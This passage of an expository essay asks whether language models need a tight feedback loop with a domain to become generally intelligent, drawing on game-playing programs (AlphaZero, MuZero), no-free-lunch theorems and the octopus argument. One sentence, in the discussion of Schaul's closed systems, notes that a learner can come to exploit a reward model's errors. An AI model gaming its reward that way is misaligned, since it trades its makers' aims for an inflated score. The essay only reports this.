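# Whether language models can become generally intelligent without a tight feedback loop to the problem domain

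## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which companies also use to write software, operate web browsers and help with research. Researchers disagree about whether such programs can become generally intelligent, which roughly means competent across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Much of the disagreement is about ability, such as how well the programs reason and how much they can keep track of. Another part is about whether text contains enough information for a system to find out what a particular task is, which even a very able system has to do.

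General ability does not tell a system which task it faces. Put a very clever person in front of an unfamiliar board game and she won't know how the pieces move or what counts as winning, and thinking harder won't help her if two different games would look the same from where she sits. What she lacks is task information: the rules, the goal, and the way the domain responds to actions. (A domain is the part of the world, or the formal system, in which a task's answers are right or wrong: a game, a programming language, a laboratory.)

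Several writers make some version of this claim. *An Introduction to General Game Learning* says that a program learning arbitrary games must work out how the game changes with time and with the player's actions, and must separately guess the goal, such as capturing the black king. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that feedback gives learning its direction, and that a system that changes itself without feedback isn't learning. Kurenkov (2018), in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw*, asks the reader to imagine a friend who explains the legal moves of a board game but not the scoring, so that the reader loses many thousands of games over several weeks before narrowly winning one. Kurenkov was criticizing the practice of training game programs from scratch, and he proposed explaining the game first, whereas Schaul emphasizes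 good feedback. People can therefore agree that information about the task has to come from somewhere and still disagree about where.

It is close to a truism that information about a task must come from somewhere. The stronger claim is that it must come from a tight feedback loop. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system acts, receives a signal about the result and adjusts. It is tight when the signal comes from the domain itself, soon and often. This stronger claim is empirical, and it is false in simple cases, as the example of a child's game will show.

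### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in stages. For the first stage, pretraining, they collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training program then looks at the token $x_t$ that actually came next and computes a penalty,

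$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is near zero if the model gave that token a probability near 1, and large if the model gave it almost none. The program then nudges the model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and does this again and again across the whole collection. Nobody enters any facts about chess or chemistry. But facts about chess and chemistry help with predicting text about them, so the weights come to hold a good deal of both.

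During pretraining, the model does not act, and its predictions do not change which token comes next in the text. It gets constant feedback on how well it predicts what people wrote, but not on what happens in the domain when somebody tries something. Schaul describes this feedback as grounded, but poorly matched to what people later want from the model and unable to take it beyond the training data.

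Developers then train the model further, a process that Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes as more piecemeal than most people realise. If a laboratory wants its model to do well in a particular area of medicine or a particular programming language, researchers find or generate a lot of text about it, clean it, remove duplicates, paraphrase it and train on the result. If they want the model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can practise through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. The reward can come from people's judgements of the answers, from a reward model (a second model trained to predict those judgements), or from a verifier (a procedure, such as a proof checker or a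 test suite, that decides whether an answer is correct).

A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, but the model can still adapt to what is in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user can paste in the rules of a newly invented game, or the error message from a program the model just wrote. Giving the model the error message creates a fairly tight feedback loop, even though the weights don't change.

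### What would count as general intelligence

A workable, though imprecise, definition of general intelligence is competence across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) similarly, as learning and reasoning at or above the human level across diverse tasks and a broad range of environments. They concede that "diverse" and "broad" are subjective and that no agreed test exists. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorted the definitions in circulation into four families and still found none satisfactory alone.

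The condition about unfamiliar tasks matters most, because without it a large enough collection of narrow skills would qualify as general intelligence. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a system with a set list of tasks and one that can handle a new kind of task by drawing on what it knows and learning the rest. The condition also makes testing harder, because a task that looks new to the examiner may be in the training text. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* warns that broad enough pretraining could let a system merely simulate learning.

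Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Level two is mastery of a family of similar tasks, such as board games, and level five covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. The scale leaves out physical tasks, as does *A Definition of AGI* (2025). This probably makes the standard easier to meet for a system trained on text, because written descriptions are likely to be least complete for physical work.

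Stricter definitions of general intelligence change the question. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to its prior knowledge and experience. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition in order to criticise it. Because this measure includes experience of some kind, the question becomes how little experience a system needs. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) reserves general intelligence for systems that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without bound. By that stricter definition, many current systems are highly competent but have low intelligence. A generally intelligent system would also have to produce knowledge that nobody has written down yet, which it couldn't get by reading.

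### Three channels

Task information can reach a learner through description, through outcome signals or through critique.

A description states the rules or the goal, or records what other people did. For example, *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) describes noughts and crosses in eight short clauses, which cover details such as the grid, the marks, whose turn it is and how to win.

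An outcome signal is feedback that the domain produces, such as a won game or a program passing its tests. In *On playing games without knowing the rules*, Batalov and Oommen (2001) observed that the game-learning programs of their time all received the rules in advance. They designed a learner that received neither the rules nor a list of valid moves, and had to work out both the rules and a strategy from the game environment's responses.

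Critique is an evaluator's opinion of an answer. The evaluator can be a person or another model, and training from human preferences uses this kind of feedback. An evaluator can be mistaken about the domain, whereas the result of a game is a fact, though someone can still record it wrongly.

### Two games on one board

The differences between these channels can be shown exactly with tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three in a row wins. In a variant called the misère version, that player loses, but everything else is the same, including when play stops. Both versions therefore have the same 255,168 possible complete games, counting different move orders separately.

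Suppose a learner gets nothing but lists of moves, without results, from players who choose their squares at random. Bayes' rule gives the effect of such data $D$ on the odds that the players are following the usual rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{usual} \mid D)}{P(\text{misère} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{usual})}{P(\text{misère})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{usual})}{P(D \mid \text{misère})}$$

A random player picks each empty square with equal probability whichever rule is in force. The last fraction is therefore exactly 1 and the odds don't move, so a million lists are no better than one for telling which rule applies. A learner could still work out from the lists that players alternate, that nobody marks a filled square and that play stops at three in a row. It could build a complete world model of the board, meaning an internal representation from which it can predict how the domain will respond.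 It could predict the next move as well as anyone could, but it couldn't tell who had won.

One sentence of description fixes this. To turn the eight clauses in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* into the rules of the variant, it is enough to change "winner" to "loser" in one of them. One finished game with its result also fixes it, provided somebody got three in a row. (About one random game in eight is a draw, and a draw is a draw under both rules.)

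A single result is enough only because the learner has already narrowed the possibilities to two games. *Move first, and become unbeatable* (Pan, 2022) analyses a third, in which both players use the same mark and whoever completes a line loses. If the first player takes the top row from left to right, the second takes the centre and then the square to its right, and the record lists these squares and shows that the first player lost, the result rules out the usual game but fits both of the others. The novice in Kurenkov's allegory, who has never played a game of any kind, has so many possibilities to rule out that it takes thousands of results. How much a learner can infer from an outcome depends on what it already knows, which is a decent argument for pretraining even if one thinks the feedback loop is essential.

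Move lists from skilled players are more useful than random ones, because a skilled player's moves depend on her goal. In the usual game, as Pan notes, a player who sees two opposing marks in a line with the third square empty has to fill that square or lose. In the variant, the opponent would lose by filling that square, so she helps him if she fills it herself. Under the usual rule, every opening leads to a draw with best play. In the variant, a corner or edge opening loses against a good opponent, and only the centre is safe. The first player avoids losing by taking the centre and then always playing directly across it from the opponent's last move. Neither player can then complete a line through the centre, and any other line the first player completed would mirror one that the second player had already lost by completing. So a strong player who keeps opening in the corner is almost certainly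 playing the usual game.

The inference almost works, but it assumes the players want to win. Two people trying to lose the usual game will play just like two people trying to win the variant.

Critique can make a learner worse. Suppose a critic assumes the usual rule while the learner is playing the variant. In every decisive game, the critic treats the loser as the winner. He doesn't object to corner openings, which are fine under the usual rule but lose under the variant. A learner that adjusts to his opinions will play steadily worse, and ten more critics with the same assumption won't help, since they will make the same mistake. Schaul makes the general point about reinforcement learning that a learner can use feedback to correct its behaviour but not to correct the feedback itself. In principle, the learner could do very well by reversing every verdict. But to know that it should, it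 would need the rule or the result of a game, and both come through the other channels.

A weak evaluator can still be useful. A critic who plays the variant badly but knows its rule can correctly say who won. The phrase "evaluators who know less than the model" covers two different defects: being worse than the model at the task, and being wrong about what the task is.

The example also shows where the strong claim fails. A player can deduce the mirroring strategy from the rule without playing a single game. Once the description is complete, the rest is calculation, at least on a board this small. In chess or Go the calculation is far too long, so a program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero needed enormous amounts of practice against itself even though it had the rules. Outside games, the description is rarely complete. *Learning to Play* (2026) says games have served AI research so well because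 their rules limit their scope. Tan and Jaiswal give the example of the question "can I eat this banana?" The answer depends on who owns the banana, what allergies the asker has, whether the meal has started and whether the banana is made of wax.

### Training, use, and going beyond the experts

People who say a model needs a feedback loop may mean that it needs one during training, while doing the job, or only to surpass the best humans. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

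For training, the question is whether a model can become competent in a domain without ever having acted in it. Text records the outcomes of many things other people have done, such as matches and laboratory experiments. Tan and Jaiswal observe that every explanation of when a banana is ripe ultimately relies on other people having safely eaten similar bananas. They take this as evidence that AGI needs a body, but it could equally be evidence that a reader can learn from other people's experience. Schaul thinks language may well be sufficient for thinking and understanding, without any grounding in the senses. He sees difficulty in a closed system, which receives no new information from outside once it has started. Such a system needs feedback that stays in line with what its makers wanted, and it must keep trying a wide enough range of things. For example, a player of the misère game who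 only ever opens on an edge will get accurate results but may never discover the centre opening. Human preferences can provide feedback that matches the makers' aims, but they have to come from outside. A reward model can sit inside the system, but the learner can come to exploit the reward model's errors. Schaul was assessing the training methods of 2024, and developers have since made much more use of rewards from verifiers.

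A system could need the feedback loop in training but not in use, or the other way round. Someone who has practised a task ten thousand times may need no feedback on the next attempt, and a model that never acted during training can still read an error message in its input and fix the bug. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that agents should never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation of it needs constant updating. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before he left the company, also regards continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. There is also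 disagreement about whether updating the input would be enough or the weights have to change as well.

The question also covers whether language models could surpass people. Physics World reports that David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaZero, told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a system what humans already know leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Fortune (2026) describes him as one of the most dogmatic advocates of reinforcement learning, which he often presented as the only route to an AI that surpasses human knowledge. He has since left Google DeepMind to found a company based on that view, and Sutton and Javed have a company too, so it seems fair to treat their enthusiasm with some caution. The Decoder notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to make substantial further progress.

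Silver's argument here is compatible with the view that text alone is enough to match a competent professional. His argument is strongest when nobody has written down the answer, but even then the system doesn't necessarily need contact with the outside world. Schaul imagines a closed system with a learner, a proof checker and a stock of conjectures that runs until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof checker provides all the feedback the system needs. A chemist with a new compound has no such checker, so somebody has to run the reaction.

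## To 2019: game programs and the rules they were given

The claim that ability can't replace task information has an exact form, which needs only two environments and one choice. An agent is anything that receives observations and picks actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. Suppose that environments $A$ and $B$ look the same to the agent. In $A$, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and action $b$ earns nothing, while in $B$ the rewards are swapped. The agent has received nothing that differs between them, so whatever procedure it follows, it picks $a$ with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected rewards are

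$$R_A = p, \qquad R_B = 1 - p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \min(R_A, R_B) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the most the agent can guarantee is 1/2, which it would get by tossing a coin. (With $n$ actions and $n$ such environments, the guarantee falls to $1/n$.) More computing power doesn't raise this limit, because it can only change $p$, and no value of $p$ earns more than 1/2 in both environments.

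An observation that differs between $A$ and $B$ breaks the tie. If the agent can see its reward, one attempt is enough. It averages a half on the first round and can collect the full reward on every later one. A true note reading "choose $a$" would work as well if the agent can read, just as one changed word separated the two versions of tic-tac-toe. The derivation therefore shows that the agent needs information that distinguishes $A$ from $B$, but leaves open whether it has to get that information by acting.

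The agent can also start with some information about which game it is in. If it has reason to think it is in $A$ with probability $q$, its expected reward is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, and by always picking the likelier action it gets the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. At $q = 0.99$ it will rarely go wrong. Pretraining could supply such a belief, but it will mislead the agent whenever the next game isn't $A$.

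### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this reasoning from two environments to all possible ones. Wolpert first published them in the 1990s and revisits them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). They prove that if every problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example with eight possible learning situations. If each has a probability of 1/8, the algorithm's expected error is 1/2, the same as guessing. The reason, according to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), is that for every distribution of cases on which a classifier does well, there is an "inverse" one on which it does badly, much as $B$ is the inverse of $A$.

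Wolpert's example compares two scientists who choose from the same set of algorithms. One holds back part of the data and uses the algorithm that predicts it best, a standard practice called cross-validation. The other uses the algorithm that predicts it worst. Both do equally well on average over all possible targets.

These theorems don't favour feedback over reading, since neither would help under their assumptions. In the version for search problems, the algorithm picks a point, learns the value there, and picks another, so it gets feedback at every step. Still, no algorithm beats random search on average, because when all functions are equally likely, the value at one point carries no information about the value at the next.

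The real world presumably isn't like that. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms tie on a finite set of functions exactly when the functions are equally likely and shuffling the inputs of any function in the set produces another function in the set. Environments $A$ and $B$ meet this condition, since swapping the two actions turns one into the other, but Igel and Toussaint think the problems people care about in practice are unlikely to. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that some algorithms outperform others if simpler problems are more probable, which counters the frequent use of the theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm can exist.

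Wolpert replies that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution of problems. Showing that the real distribution isn't uniform isn't enough to establish which algorithm suits it. On his account, performance is an inner product of two vectors, one describing the algorithm and the other describing how probable each problem is, so it depends on how well the two are aligned. That seems right, and it makes the issue for language models an empirical one that no theorem will settle. Human text might align a model very well with the tasks people actually have, or only with the ones they write about.

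### A measure with a reward channel

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did commit themselves to a distribution. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

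This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that it's also hard to build a test from the measure, because a computer can only approach its value in the limit.

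The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical construction called AIXI, which no computer could run. After each action it receives an observation and a reward. It then works out how probable each environment is, given everything that has happened and the $2^{-K}$ weights, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. With all that computing power, it still can't do anything about the pair at the start of this section. If $A$ and $B$ are equally complex and each pays out only once, they contribute

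$$2^{-K}p + 2^{-K}(1-p) = 2^{-K}$$

to the score of every agent, AIXI included. Legg and Hutter give a grimmer example, in which a questioner points to $10 notes one at a time and hands over each note when the player answers "yes". On the thirteenth note he shoots anyone who says yes. Answering yes is the intelligent choice, they say, and a player too dim to have noticed the pattern might survive.

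Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal as the way to tell an agent its goal, so the formula doesn't prove that intelligence requires feedback, even though its ideal agent gets the signal too. They considered two alternatives. Building the goal in would limit the agent to that one goal. Explaining it in words works for people, but not well for cats and dogs, and it assumes more language than one can expect of agents in general. Reward was a sensible choice in 2007, but a language model can be told its goal in words.

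Specialized programs do badly on this measure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked ranks higher. DeepMind's game programs from 2016 to 2019 are more informative here because the company gave them less and less information about their games.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

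AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built it from "policy networks", which propose moves, and "value networks", which estimate who is winning. The blog post *Planning in LLMs* describes the training. A policy network first learned to predict the next move in records of expert games, which is close to what a language model does in pretraining. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The value network learned from 30 million separate positions and the results of the games the copy had played out from them.

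During matches, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. The network that imitated people worked better for suggesting moves in that search than the one that had improved through self-play. The designers guessed that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 and then, in 2016, the world champion Lee Sedol. It had received the rules, a large collection of human games and the results of its own games.

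DeepMind then left out the human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, played about five million games against itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered standard human corner sequences and came to prefer others that people hadn't known. But it was late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out that five million games is "vastly more" than Lee had played to become a champion. So in Go, human experience was a shortcut that a program could do without if it could play enough games.

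AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list what they supplied. The main item was perfect knowledge of the rules, which AlphaZero used to work out the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves, to detect the end of a game and to score it. The rules also determined how the program encoded positions and moves as numbers. Training repeats the following cycle:

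1. A neural network with weights $\theta$ takes in a position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move and $v$ is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so at first the output is worthless.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
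3. The program draws a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

5. The next games use the new weights.

The first term of $l$ is small when the network predicted the result correctly, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the weights from growing too large. The cycle works because looking ahead usually improves on the network's first guess. The network learns to immediately give the answer that previously took 800 simulations, so the next search starts from better guesses.

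Silver and colleagues tested the trained programs in matches of 100 games, at one minute per move:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

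Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on human expertise. The training times look short because 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish in chess is a bit uncertain, since the two programs ran on very different hardware. But AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, which suggests that it evaluated positions much better.

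*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. Only the training method is general, though. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess can't play shogi.

MuZero removed the rules from the search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced AlphaZero's simulator with three learned functions:

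$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

MuZero's function $h$ turns past observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ takes a hidden state and predicts move probabilities and an expected result, as in AlphaZero. MuZero plans by applying $g$ repeatedly. In training, it runs the functions through five steps of recorded play and adjusts them so that their predictions match the actual rewards, the move probabilities from the search and the eventual results. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board. This is a world model in a rather minimal sense, since it only has to predict what matters for choosing moves.

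MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. Its world model still worked well when Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. They then ran the same method on 57 Atari video games, and it beat the previous best program on 42. More search helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

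MuZero mastered Go without using the rules to plan, but the environment still applied them. It supplied the legal moves at each real turn, updated the board, and returned the result at the end of the game. MuZero could consider illegal moves during its search, but the network soon stopped proposing them because they never occurred in the games it learned from. The designers also used their own knowledge of the rules. For chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted some draws.

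### Information and computation

AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go without learning a single fact that the rules didn't already imply. Go involves no chance and no hidden information, and with a limit on length every game ends. So each position $s$ has a definite value for the player whose turn it is:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} z(s) & \text{if the game is over,} \\ \max_a \left[-V(s_a)\right] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

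where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign is there because a good position for the opponent is a bad one for the player. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the rules. With unlimited time, a computer could work backwards from the final positions and read off a best move in every position, without ever playing anybody. Unlimited time is a lot to ask, however. *Learning to Play* puts the number of chess positions at about $10^{47}$, and at AlphaZero's speed, looking at each of them once would take roughly $4 \times 10^{34}$ years.

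Self-play approximates that calculation. Anyone with the rules, the training program and the same starting point for its random numbers could in principle regenerate all 21 million games. The finished network is a very large file, but it is simple in Kolmogorov's sense because a fairly short program produces it. A commenter on *Planning in LLMs* remarks that Go consists entirely of its tree of possible games, so a program with a perfect simulator can keep improving without further data. For any self-improvement scheme, the commenter suggests asking about the source of the improvement, which for AlphaZero is computation.

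MuZero's early games gave it information about the rules, such as what happens to a surrounded stone. But the rules of Go fit on a page, so most of what it gained from playing must also have come from computation.

This makes AlphaZero weaker evidence than it looks for the view that a system must learn from the world. Its feedback loop was about as tight as one could design, and without it the program would have played very badly. But its information about Go came from a description, the rules that programmers wrote down. AlphaZero is equally weak evidence for the opposite view, that a clever enough system can work everything out by itself, because few domains come with a complete description.

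### When nobody can write down the rules

If the description is wrong, more computation makes a program better at playing by the wrong rules. Go's *ko* rule, for example, forbids an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position. A program whose simulator omitted this rule could practise for 21 million games and become superb at illegal tactics, and nothing in its training would reveal the mistake. The commenter makes a similar point about MuZero, whose world model could miss a critical rule, and says the remedy is to let it play real games from time to time and correct the model. This feedback gives the program information that it couldn't get from more computation.

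Schrittwieser and colleagues had this kind of domain in mind, and mention robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas where no perfect simulator exists. MuZero can plan without a simulator, but it needs an environment in which it can act an enormous number of times. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames, or about ten and a half years of continuous play at normal speed. A version designed to use less data needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and still scored a median of 731% of a human tester's level. One robot arm could perhaps train for 39 days, but not if every mistake broke something.

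It also needs a reward. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) observes that a game must have specified channels for input, output and reward, which an arbitrary computer program lacks. An office or a hospital doesn't have a score counter either, so somebody has to decide what counts as success and how to measure it. A result that shows only success or failure carries at most one bit, so $k$ of them can separate at most $2^k$ hypotheses. Someone who saw only whether companies went bankrupt could therefore observe many of them without learning how to run one. MuZero did well partly because it saw the whole board after every move.

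The distinction between information and computation is less clear outside games. Quantum mechanics in principle determines how two well-characterised molecules will react, so a chemist who mixes them is arguably getting the answer to a calculation that would take too much computing power. No theory determines which infection a particular patient has, so a doctor has to test for it. In practice, both the chemist and the doctor have to observe the result. A system can therefore replace experience with computation, as AlphaZero did, where people can write a good enough simulator or a reliable checker, but it can't do so safely elsewhere.

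### Rules supplied at run time

AlphaZero's programmers knew which games it would play and coded each one in advance. In general game playing, a field that goes back to work by Jacques Pitrat in 1968, programmers don't know which games their program will be given. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (Kostka, Kwiecień and colleagues, 2017) describes the game as one of the program's inputs. *Regular Games* (2025) traces the field to the belief that an intelligent agent should be able to play any game it is given, and reports that the field's main annual competition, which Stanford researchers started, ran from 2005 to 2016.

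The competition used a formal notation, the Game Description Language. According to *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015), a description in this language lists the players, the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move, the conditions for ending and the goals. A program given such a description therefore has complete information about its task. The language has no built-in boards, decks of cards or addition, so each description has to define them. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) counts this as an advantage, because the program then has to infer useful knowledge from the rules themselves.

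It also makes the language awkward to use. *Ludii* (2019) reports that enlarging tic-tac-toe from a three-by-three to a four-by-four grid requires changing many lines, that Go is difficult to write down, and that chess takes too much computing to be playable. But *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* (2022) recounts a proof that the language, with an extension for chance and hidden information, can express any finite game.

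These programs were general within the narrow domain of games, if generality means competence on unfamiliar tasks. They could make sensible moves, without practice, in a game new to both them and their programmers, because the rules let them simulate what would follow. They were still much weaker than specialist programs because they lacked the judgement that AlphaZero builds up over millions of games. A lack of information can't have been the reason, since the rules they were given defined the game completely.

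Later competitions gave programs less information. Kostka and colleagues describe a video game competition from 2014 in which programs got no written rules but could simulate the effects of a move before making it. A 2016 competition used text adventures, such as *Zork*, where the player types commands and reads what happens. Programs received only the game's prose, without rules or even a list of valid commands. The winner scored 18 out of 100. It learned by trial and error, and on other text adventures it usually needed at least 200 plays to reach its best score.

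Kostka and colleagues thought that fully solving this problem would amount to building a strong AI, meaning one with human-level understanding. Their program, Golovin, got some of its information about the task from text. They trained its language models on 3,000 fantasy books and collected about 250,000 command patterns from tutorials and from the text of other games. On 50 test games, it did better than the competition winner on 12 and worse on 11. They had kept all data about those games out of its preparation, so any advantage it had before its first command came from text about other games and fictional worlds.

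## From 2020: what a model can learn about a domain from text alone

Golovin took some hints from fantasy novels and game tutorials. The language models of the 2020s learned from a large share of the public web, which raised the question of how much a model can learn from text about a domain where it has never acted.

### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for a strict limit on what a model can learn from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they separate the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what the speaker wants to convey by it. What people want to convey is usually about something outside language. A model gets only form in pretraining, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn meaning.

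They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies well. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions, and asks how B's copy turned out. The octopus can send the kind of encouraging reply that B usually sent, but it can't build the catapult. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus doesn't know how to help.

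The bear example is less of a problem now than it was in 2020. The octopus had only overheard two people chatting, whereas people have written a lot online about bears and sticks, and current chatbots readily give advice on both. The catapult example is harder because A asks for the result of an action. Even if text includes results from other people's catapults, it can't include results from one that nobody has built.

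Some facts about meaning cannot be learned from text alone. If our world were mirrored and the words "left" and "right" were also swapped, people would write exactly the same sentences as we do, so a model could not learn from reading which of the two worlds it was in. It could answer every written question about left and right correctly, and would go wrong only if it had to steer something. One labelled photograph would correct the mistake. The argument from form is therefore correct about such facts, but the gap may be small enough to close with very little contact with the world.

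Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on the internet, and argue that it couldn't work out what a program does when it runs. But they accept that a model could learn meaning from form combined with data about what the form refers to. The web has a lot of data like this. Programmers post their code with its output or the error it caused, and chess players publish their games with the results. The text on these pages is still only form, but some of it records outcome signals.

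### Predicting more than the writer knew

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that training a model to predict human text doesn't limit it to the abilities of the humans who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone with a computer can pick two large prime numbers, multiply them, and post the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a scientific paper after running the experiment, while a model that predicts the results from the methods has to work out what happened without running it.

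Yudkowsky's argument shows that training can reward abilities beyond human level but, as several readers replied, not how far training will get. One of them described a version of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move before choosing your own. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program trained on it will win only a third of the time. Training may likewise leave a language model far from perfect prediction.

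The penalty from pretraining gives a rough idea of how weakly it rewards such feats. A model that can't factor will give each digit of a 100-digit prime a probability of about 1/10, at a cost of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ per digit, or about 230 for the whole number. If one such prime turns up in every billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average penalty per token by

$$\frac{230}{10^9} \approx 0.0000002.$$

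Learning half of a factoring method would improve a model's predictions by almost nothing, so training also has no gradual path to follow. A model is much more likely to learn common patterns that it can pick up in stages, and many of those come from records of real events.

Another reader suggested that a model might do its most useful reasoning by reproducing the steps people write down when they think something through. The text would then supply methods as well as facts. The model would reach correct conclusions for the same reasons people do, and would have no particular advantage where the human method fails.

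### How an imitator can win

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. First, people give inconsistent answers, and a model that gives the average answer avoids much of their error. Second, people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about insects will sound like an entomologist.

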